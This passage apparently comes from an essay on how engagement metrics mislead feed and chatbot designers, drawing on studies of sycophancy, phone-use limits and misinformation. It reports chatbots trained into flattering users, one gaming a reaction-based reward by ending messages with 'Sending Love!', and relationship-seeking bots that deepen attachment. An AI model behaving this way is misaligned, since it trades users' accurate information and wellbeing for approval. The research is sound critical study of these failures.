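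But complaints are a poor routine measure, because they arrive after the launch, come from whoever is angriest, and conflict with one another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Fortune (2026) described another backlash the following February, when the company retired GPT-4o, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Many of these people had had months to think about it, so their attachment is hard to dismiss as a hasty reaction. They may have wanted the warmth and been willing to lose the flattery, but we can't tell that from a choice between two whole models.

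The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update, but this had little effect on the launch because OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy. In May the company promised to add such tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to consider an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

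OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to reduce sycophancy in the company's next major model. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and made that score a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The model may have partly learned to satisfy the scorer, but the live results make it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement. This is the clearest reduction in sycophancy OpenAI has documented, and the company achieved it by penalizing a behaviour it had decided was bad, without changing when or how it asked users for ratings.

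### Why training magnifies a small bias

Researchers had doubts about approval ratings well before the GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on such preferences makes a chatbot agree with users more.

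They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Training aims for high reward while keeping the model close to its starting version. In the ideal case, the result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the developer optimizes. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β rises, high-reward answers increasingly replace the others. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If the developer optimizes only lightly, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

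The reward gap comes from people's ratings of pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that they do to the chance that they don't. If the reward model fits people's choices perfectly, the reward gap is the average of these log-odds.

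Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure her cold. To keep the sum short, the chatbot has only two possible answers, one agreeing and one correcting her, and before training it agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward gap is then

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The starting odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e^(0.405β), which is 1.5^β. At β = 5 the odds are 0.25 × 7.59 ≈ 1.90, so the chatbot agrees about 65% of the time. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for raters who choose agreement only 40% of the time.

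| Strength of optimization (β) | Chatbot agrees, if 60% of choices favour agreement | Chatbot agrees, if 40% of choices favour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

If raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, strong optimization produces a chatbot that almost always agrees. Better measurement could reverse this even if people's considered judgements favoured correction by only a modest majority. If the same raters favoured agreement only 40% of the time when asked the next morning, a developer could train on those later answers and get a chatbot that almost always corrects the user.

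When there are many possible answers, the majority's choice is a less reliable guide. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters usually choose agreement but the average reward favours correction, because a few agreeing answers lose almost every comparison. Heavy optimization can also reverse the direction if a few answers on one side have extremely high rewards.

A more accurate reward model would not remove the bias, because even a perfect one would reproduce it. Collecting a million more ratings of the two antibiotics answers would establish the 60% more precisely, but the reward gap implied by those choices would still be 0.405. An inaccurate model can distort the bias, and in one constructed example it reverses it. If people would choose differently after some thought, engineers who improve the model's fit are working on the wrong part of the system.

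To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So these reward models score corrections higher on most prompts, but training on them still makes a large minority of cases worse. The proportion may well be different for short stories and business plans, which don't have answers one can look up.

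### Correcting the reward instead of the question

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They set it just high enough that training leaves the rate of agreement where it started:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers / average e^(β × reward) for correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the antibiotics example, the penalty is 0.405, which exactly cancels the gap, so the chatbot keeps agreeing 20% of the time however hard the developer optimizes. Of all the ways to stop the increase, this one keeps the chatbot closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But it only prevents training from making the problem worse, and the chatbot still tells one user in five that antibiotics will cure her cold.

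The penalty also requires software that can detect agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Agreement is often implicit, and a chatbot trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the software misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. Even if the penalty works perfectly, it doesn't fix the problem through better measurement, because the raters' preferences don't change and the developer overrides them when the belief is false.

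Changing who rates the answers might count as such a repair. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that ratings produce more sycophancy when they come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who believes antibiotics cure colds will tend to favour an answer that shares the mistake, while an independent rater may know better. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier to train on than ratings from paid evaluators, who at least didn't write the prompt.

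### Longer-run measures in practice

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". By August it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Neither post explains how the company measures long-term satisfaction or whether it trains on the results. The only longer-run measure the August post specifies is retention, meaning whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and daily return had favoured the flattering update in April.

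Commercial pressure makes retention an even more questionable substitute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback, according to Schechner and colleagues. He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

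Meta tried choosing an immediate signal that was linked to users' later behaviour. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-percentage-point higher rate of Love reactions went with 8% higher odds of still being active, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up reactions. The team trained a reward model to predict Love reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave Love reactions the most weight received 28% more of them.

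The chatbot also became bubblier. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and when the team optimized too hard, it began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People already used hearts to say goodbye, so such lines were a good way to collect them. Users who enjoyed the service may have both left hearts and come back, but that doesn't mean prompting someone to leave a heart will bring them back. The signal became less informative once the chatbot learned to elicit it, so it failed the second half of the test for repair.

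Han and colleagues warn that retention itself is much harder to model, and a study of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, illustrates why. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 aspects of what a user would do next, such as voicing an insight, complaining or returning within some number of days. Using a simulated user, they then replayed 1,500 openings from real conversations and chose the chatbot's replies by different combinations of these predictions. A separate model estimated whether the user would return.

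Choosing replies only by whether the user was predicted to return achieved little, because any one reply has only a faint effect on whether someone visits days later. A combination of 26 signals did more than twice as well. But choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the combination's gain in predicted retention. Simulated users of this agreeable chatbot wrote shorter messages and showed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower distress to people disclosing less, and treat the result as sycophancy. A company that measured only retention would have had almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot, which used all 26 signals.

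The 26-signal combination raised users' appreciation and positive feeling without significantly changing their distress, and a chatbot trained this way significantly improved retention in a live test. However, the weights on the signals reflect the developers' view of good support, and most of the signals are immediate reactions. A depression symptom questionnaire would be closer to what the service is for, but Zhu and colleagues found it impractical at this scale because surveys burden users, and those who drop out differ from those who stay. Any developer who wants to survey users again a month later faces the same difficulty.

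Researchers have also trained models on preferences between whole conversations, which at least lets raters notice when a model praises the user constantly. Hindsight feedback goes further by collecting ratings after raters see the outcome. But this gives raters new facts as well as more time, so it is more a remedy for false beliefs than for short-term bias.

### Whether better ratings would be enough

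Better measurement could probably repair much of the short-term bias in chatbots, but the evidence is weaker than for feeds. Facebook used survey answers in its ranking, and the answers improved. OpenAI, Meta and the makers of Ash have not published a comparable result for delayed ratings. They have documented a direct penalty for sycophancy, a quick reaction that the chatbot learned to solicit, and retention, which can rise with flattery.

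The missing experiment is fairly simple. A company could have a random sample of users try two versions of a chatbot for a few weeks each, in random order, then ask which one they would keep and whether either had flattered them too much. If most users chose the blunter version after rating its individual answers lower, the company would have found short-term bias and could train on the later judgments instead. It would still have to check that those judgments remained informative once it trained on them.

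Some flattery would still get high ratings in a delayed survey. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o might choose it again no matter how many weeks had passed. The user with the cold will probably recover within two weeks, credit the antibiotics and give the chatbot the top rating. The survey would also leave out anyone else the advice affected, such as the other party to a quarrel, a case Cheng and colleagues have studied in experiments.

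## Self-control failure: using what one would rather use less

Asking people after a delay helps when their later judgment differs from their first reaction. But some people already hold the later judgment and act against it. For example, a nurse gets home at nine and opens a video app, knowing that she will still be watching at midnight and will be tired and annoyed with herself in the morning.

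Most of the videos are funny, and she would say so tonight or next week. If the company asked her after each one whether it was worth her time, she could honestly say yes forty times and still wish she had stopped at ten.

This is a self-control failure, not short-term bias. If asked at breakfast, the nurse would have given her considered judgement, but doing so would not have changed what she did that evening. Her complaint is also about how much she watches, so surveys about individual items would miss it.

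### Why longer sessions can be better or worse

Kleinberg and colleagues' potato chip model shows why a company can't detect this failure by measuring how long people stay. In the model's version of the nurse's evening, she watches a stream of videos, and four quantities matter.

- The value, v, is what an average video is worth to system 2, her forward-looking side, while system 2 is still interested.
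- The span, q, is the probability after each video that this interest lasts for another one.
- The outside option, W, is what she gives up by watching one more video, which in her case is mostly sleep.
- The "moreishness", p, is the probability that a video appeals to system 1, her impulsive side. When that happens she goes straight on to the next video without considering whether to leave.

While system 2 is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as one video after another appeals to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, which are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost her W each. Adding the two parts gives

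session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A rise in q or in p makes the session longer. A rise in p always makes her worse off, but a rise in q makes her better off if the videos are worth more than the outside option. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Considered utility |
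|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Longer span (q = 0.923, p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.92) | 10 | 11.5 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Suppose the company tests two changes to the feed, and each lengthens her sessions from 11 videos to 14. One raises her utility by a third and the other cuts it by a third, but the viewing records look the same. If the company keeps choosing whatever lengthens sessions, and moreishness is all it can change, it will stop at p ≈ 0.91, where she watches twenty videos and gets no net benefit from the evening. If the company went any further, she would quit "cold turkey", because a visit would leave her worse off than staying away.

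The company shouldn't always aim for the least moreish content. A good thriller is hard to put down partly because it is good, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that some moreishness can be best for the user when value rises with it.

The model explains staying too long better than it explains opening the app. In the model, System 2 decides whether to visit and correctly forecasts the evening, so a user never starts a session that she expects to regret on balance. If the nurse's evenings really are worse than not watching at all, the model can't explain why she opens the app, unless a link from a friend took her there without her deciding to go.

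### What people do when someone offers them a limit

One way to find self-control failures is to let people restrict their own future use and see whether they do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in spring and summer 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

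A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit mid-session. Most people could "snooze" a limit, usually after a delay of two to twenty minutes. The researchers didn't pay anyone to set limits, but 89% of the group at some point set limits low enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the final survey. Over twelve weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who were happy with how much they used the apps would have no reason to pay for a tool that interrupts them.

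Participants predicted their own use fairly well. Those without limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about six minutes a day, or 4%. So the nurse is fairly typical, at least in her foresight.

In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Participants predicted this persistence accurately. They also knew about the payments three weeks ahead but hardly cut down early, though this could have made the paid period easier.

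Economists often define addiction as this combination of habit and self-control problems, with each making the other worse. Allcott and colleagues used it to estimate how much use would disappear if people had no self-control problems. They started from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, which was 24.3 minutes a day. From the way the effect of the payments faded, they calculated that one extra minute of daily use over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the following three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. The added use strengthens the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is

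24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the 153 minutes.

Unlike the measured 22 minutes, the 48 minutes is an estimate that depends on the model. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. But the calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave higher figures. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers had helped them set limits that matched their own ideal use. About half of the time saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone.

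Participants varied widely around the average. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. In a later brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute less than ten minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of the participants, and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. A platform that rationed everyone's viewing would therefore annoy many people who are happy with how much they watch.

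### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

People can keep returning to something they no longer enjoy much. Psychologists call the pull to return "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how each changed over a month of conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life; at the other, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

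After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

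Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week the participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder than users of the relationship-avoiding ones. The difference grew over the month, although much of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. A month with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones.

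Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by changes in their own ratings, and 23% fell into a group that wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Noisy ratings will put some people in this group by chance, so the comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of politics with a relationship-avoiding one, there was also about one more.

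This experiment provides some of the evidence on later ratings that developers haven't published about short-term bias in chatbots. Asking users on the twentieth day would have reduced the friendly chatbots' advantage but not reversed it.

The study is more limited as evidence of self-control failure. The researchers decided how often people talked to the chatbot, so nobody could overuse it, and the study didn't test whether people wanted to use it less. Being sad that something is over is also a rather mild form of wanting. But the results show that attachment can grow while enjoyment declines, and a company that judges its chatbot by whether users come back would see only the attachment.

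### What retention can and cannot detect

Companies care about retention because a platform needs users tomorrow as well as today. They value clicks and viewing time largely because these are supposed to bring people back. Optimizing for retention also looks like a remedy for overuse, since people who regret spending their evenings on a platform should eventually leave it.

In the model they do leave, but late. As the videos become more moreish, the nurse's utility falls from 9 to 1 and she still visits every night. She leaves only at the last step, to p = 0.92, so the retention figures don't change until then. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest making better use of the same data by looking at who stops coming. A user with a more attractive alternative (W = 1.5) starts with a utility of 3.5. If the feed becomes more moreish (p = 0.8), her utility falls to −1 and she stays away, but if the span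 lengthens instead, it rises to 5. If sessions lengthen while the number of visitors falls, the company therefore has reason to suspect that it has made the feed more moreish.

This warning holds only if people decide calmly whether to visit. If they open the app out of habit, they will keep coming even when a visit does them no good. More than 70% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking, which seems more like habit than a system 2 decision.

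Habit isn't proof of harm either. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can reflect learning or investment, as when someone gets better at finding good posts or builds a circle of friends. Someone who opens a language course every morning may look identical in the retention data to someone who opens a gossip feed, even if only one of them would be glad to lose the habit.

Meta's Retentive Relevance survey adds stated preferences, but it asks viewers to forecast how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they have just seen. Bakhshi and colleagues counted almost any amount of viewing the next day as a return. The answers were especially useful for predicting whether people would return when the platform had little data about them. For these people, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment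 did.

The nurse would also answer "very likely", and she would be right, but she couldn't use that answer to say she wishes it were otherwise. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study would have had the same problem, since the relationship-seeking chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship while the chatbots' advantage in enjoyment was shrinking. A more useful question for a company would be "Would you be glad to find yourself back here tomorrow night?"

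When Meta used the predicted answers in its ranking for fourteen days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session in every 3,300, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Whether the extra sessions were good for people depends on who had them, and the count is the same whether they came from the nurse or from someone who had been missing out. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a test this short can't establish whether users benefit in the longer run.

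Retention does reflect some unwanted use. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies "tolerance", in which people click on something out of curiosity, realize they don't want it and carry on for a while anyway. Users reported that this wasted their time and put them off the platform. When the researchers stopped treating such behaviour as a sign of interest on a large video platform, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this problem, because bored and disappointed users leave, but they have no such reason to fix overuse that keeps people coming back. As Zou and colleagues note, people may return to a platform out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative.

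### Goals, limits and regret

The most direct remedy is to ask people how much they want to use the product. Allcott and colleagues asked participants before their experiment began, and 40% said they would ideally have cut their phone use by more than a fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing such answers with what people do. In the example, the nurse wants to watch ten videos but watches fourteen, and the gap of four measures moreishness without relying on a theory about her better self.

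This works better than asking the nurse how satisfied she was and checking whether her ratings fall as sessions get longer. In the model, ratings fall in the longest sessions only if moreishness is greater than span. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, her longer sessions are on average her better ones, because they tend to happen on nights when the videos held her interest. A company that looked only at this pattern would find no problem, although more than a quarter of what she watched was unwanted.

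A stated goal helps only if the software acts on it. Suppose the nurse says on Sunday that she wants half an hour of videos a night. After half an hour, the company could stop ranking videos higher for how long she is predicted to watch them, or it could put a break into the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little moreishness. It gives viewers who are only hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested carry on. If many people leave at the breaks, the videos may have been keeping them hooked rather than interested.

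Limits go further because they let a person's goal restrict what she does, but it is hard to decide how firm to make them. A limit that nobody can lift will sometimes stop her from watching something she has good reason to watch, and she may abandon the tool. If she can dismiss the limit with a tap, it will barely restrain her. The limits people set in the experiment would have cut their pre-study use by 53 minutes on a typical day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people snoozed the limits.

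A short delay may be a good compromise. If someone with a half-hour limit has to wait two minutes for more, the temptation may fade while she waits, and if she still wants to watch, she can. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied the delay to study this trade-off, but left the comparison to a separate paper. In their brief they observe that the tools built into phones mostly let users override a limit at once, and that few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus. Only 5% of the people in their study were already using an app to limit their phone use. Since 89% set effective limits when someone showed them how, the low figure is a poor measure of demand.

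Regret is the third thing a company could ask about, and by then the person knows how the evening went. But regret is a risky target for training. A user who never visits has nothing to regret, so a system could minimize regret by being dull. It could also lower reported regret without improving the evening, for instance by closing each session with a cheerful list of everything the viewer had learned. Goals have a similar weakness, because a company that wanted users to stay within their goals could encourage them to set generous ones. It would do better to ask for goals away from the app, when the user isn't already watching.

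People can also judge individual features. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if they would also choose it in advance. Both kinds increase viewing time, so to tell them apart a company would have to ask users. It could let a random sample of users decide on Sunday whether videos should play automatically during the coming week, and compare their choices with autoplay's effect on their viewing. The distinction has begun to matter in court. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

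### Why should the planning self win?

All these remedies give some priority to what a person plans in advance over what they choose in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues do this openly by counting only system 2's preferences as real. Allcott and colleagues build it into their model's definition of a self-control problem, which is consuming more than one would have chosen in advance.

A critic can fairly object that giving more weight to the nurse's preference at breakfast because she formed it earlier is a value judgement, not a measurement. At breakfast she is rested and perhaps a little puritanical. She doesn't yet feel the tiredness she will feel at nine, after a twelve-hour shift, when videos may be the only thing she has the energy to enjoy. People's plans can be as foolish as their impulses, so her earlier preference isn't necessarily the better one.

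The $4.20 that people offer to pay for limits shows only what the planner prefers, because the planner is the one who fills in the form and makes the offer. It is not evidence that the person as a whole sides with the planner.

People's behaviour once the limits were in force is better evidence. After many evenings with a limit, they could drop the limits for good, and only about 4% did. Most of the rest kept them for weeks after anyone had last asked about them. If the planner had been badly wrong about what those evenings were like, we would expect more people to have dropped the limits. Later regret is similar evidence. If the nurse says both before and after the evening that she should watch less, a poor forecast can't explain her judgement, though she doesn't make either judgement while she is tired at nine o'clock.

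People also don't seem to care very much about the disputed time while they are using the apps. Participants gave up 39% of their use of the six apps for $2.50 an hour, so much of it was worth less than that to them even in the moment. This means less is lost by wrongly favoring their plans to cut back, but it also makes the benefit of cutting back look modest. Access to limits had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being. The payments, which reduced use more, improved it by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness or anxiety.

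None of these replies removes the value judgement, but a feed that learns only from behaviour makes one too, because it counts only the acting self's preferences. The designer has to decide how much weight to give the planner and the acting self, as do economists who study welfare under inconsistent choices. A limit with a short delay at least doesn't decide in advance which of them prevails. The planner can make the acting self stop and think, but if the acting self still wants another video two minutes later, she can watch it.

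Choosing between the nurse's judgements is also different from inventing one for her, because her wish at breakfast and her wish at nine o'clock are both actual preferences that anyone could have recorded.

### A repair that needs more than a better question

For most adults, then, addressing self-control failure doesn't require idealized preferences. People can say how much they want to use a product, and their answers are steady enough that they will restrict themselves for months. But asking people what they want helps less here than it does with short-term bias. A feed that shows the nurse only videos she rates highly may well keep her up later. The product has to be able to put her answer ahead of her behaviour, through a limit, a pause or a ranking that stops rewarding viewing time after she has had enough. A good randomized trial of limits found a moderate effect. None of these studies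 trained a feed or a chatbot on people's goals, so the second half of the test for repair, whether the answers stay informative under training, remains open.

A company that makes money from viewing time also has little reason to try. Wanting to keep its users gives it a reason only where overuse eventually drives people away.

Teenagers are a harder case. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, and they warn that adolescents may not yet have well-formed views about how much social media is good for them in the long run. A fourteen-year-old who has never thought about how much she wants to scroll has no considered judgement for the company to measure. Her parents can set a limit, but that limit reflects their judgement of what is good for her, or their guess about what she will later wish she had done.

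## Misinformation: approval given on false beliefs

The adults who set limits on their phones could predict their own use well, which is a good reason to take their plans seriously. Someone with a false belief can be just as calm and consistent and still approve of the wrong thing. Whether a better question would help depends on how that person could find out the truth. Take three people:

- A parent shares an invented story about a teacher at the local school. If anyone had asked whether it was true, the parent would have had doubts.
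- A shopper buys a television because a chatbot told him it had 8K resolution. He will believe this until he unpacks it.
- A man has come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his colleagues are spying on him. Nothing he is likely to see will persuade him otherwise.

A question at the right moment might stop the parent, and a rating a week later would capture the shopper's disappointment. But the man who is suspicious of his colleagues will praise the chatbot no matter when anyone asks him.

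### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

People often share things they wouldn't call true. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 American social media users fifteen true and fifteen false headlines about the pandemic. They randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

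Discernment is the proportion of true headlines a person says yes to, minus the proportion of false ones. Someone who would share 9 of 15 true headlines and 6 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones when they judged accuracy than when they decided what to share. The difference between true and false headlines was 0.66 standard deviations for accuracy and only 0.12 for sharing. 32.4% more people were willing to share the false headlines than thought they were accurate.

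Pennycook and colleagues attribute this partly to inattention. In a second experiment, they first asked people to judge the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19. This nearly tripled discernment between true and false headlines in what people then said they would share.

Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. The accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge", while the sharing question began "Would you consider". Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people distinguished better between accurate and inaccurate content when the sharing question also asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. The original comparison may therefore underestimate how much people think about accuracy when they share. But if one short phrase makes people more careful,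 adding it would be a very easy remedy.

These reminders, which researchers call accuracy prompts, have a fairly consistent effect in surveys. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined twenty of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's willingness to share averaged 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. With a prompt, the averages were 0.309 and 0.404. The gap between true and false headlines grew from 0.055 to 0.095, a large relative improvement mainly because the gap was so small to begin with, and people were still willing to share a lot of false headlines.

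The prompts help only when people can recognize a falsehood. They reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated as inaccurate, and Pennycook and Rand warn that they will not help when most of a group believes the claim. In the studies that included attention checks, the prompts also had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks.

Researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives. Some of them worked together to resolve the question in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), which analysed data from 27,828 people in seventy ways. The prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in every analysis, although the effect of the prompt that asks about a single headline differed by party.

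Effects on real platforms are much smaller. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by Meta on 33 million Facebook users. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, one ad about accuracy reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%, or about six people in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, in which users received about three of these ads, the researchers detected no effect.

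On Twitter, a separate team showed people about three such ads a day for more than a week. Active users who had previously shared misinformation became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content. The effect seems to wear off quickly, so a platform would have to keep repeating the ads. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a related approach and reported null results from two Twitter campaigns that showed people a video about emotional manipulation.

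An accuracy prompt is a nearly pure case of repair by measurement, because it gives people no new facts but makes their reposts a slightly better guide to what they think is worth sharing. A platform could go further by asking a sample of readers whether each post is accurate and training its ranking on the answers, though none of these experiments tried that. This would probably lower the ranking of posts that readers recognize as false, but it would also reward authors for making false stories more believable.

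The prompt can be shown without anyone deciding what is true, which Pennycook and Rand count as an advantage. But Meta still had to decide which posts were misinformation to find out whether its ads worked. It relied on fact-checkers, a representative group of users and an automated classifier.

### Asking other readers

If the parent would have believed the story even after a pause, the platform can ask other people. X does this with Community Notes. Users propose notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

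The software infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in simplified form it explains every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose raters with a viewpoint of +1 like a note and raters with a viewpoint of −1 dislike it. The software can attribute this pattern to a slant of +1 in the note, so it gives the note little credit for helpfulness. If both groups like the note, slant can't explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score rises. X shows the note when that score passes a threshold.

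In laboratory studies cited by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, groups of only fifteen people identified misinformation as accurately as professional fact-checkers. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites evidence that crowd workers overrate the truth of a statement when they like the person who made it. Requiring agreement between raters with different viewpoints should reduce this bias, at least when those raters like different people.

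Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in spring 2023. X eventually displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts with undisplayed notes that had been spreading in the same way up to that point. They then estimated how much the displayed note changed over the next 48 hours:

| Measure | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
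|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ so much because notes arrive late. The average post would have reached 2,234 reposts without a note, and the note prevented 259. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts that would have followed the note's appearance, about three quarters of the total came before it.

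*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* contrasts two findings by the same researchers. One study found that Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, while a later analysis found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

The latest evidence suggests that notes don't make the users they correct more careful in future. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared users whose posts received a visible note with users who wrote similar posts but whose notes never appeared. A first correction changed the number of original posts by −0.1%, with a margin of error under three percentage points either way, and did not significantly change the number of misleading posts.

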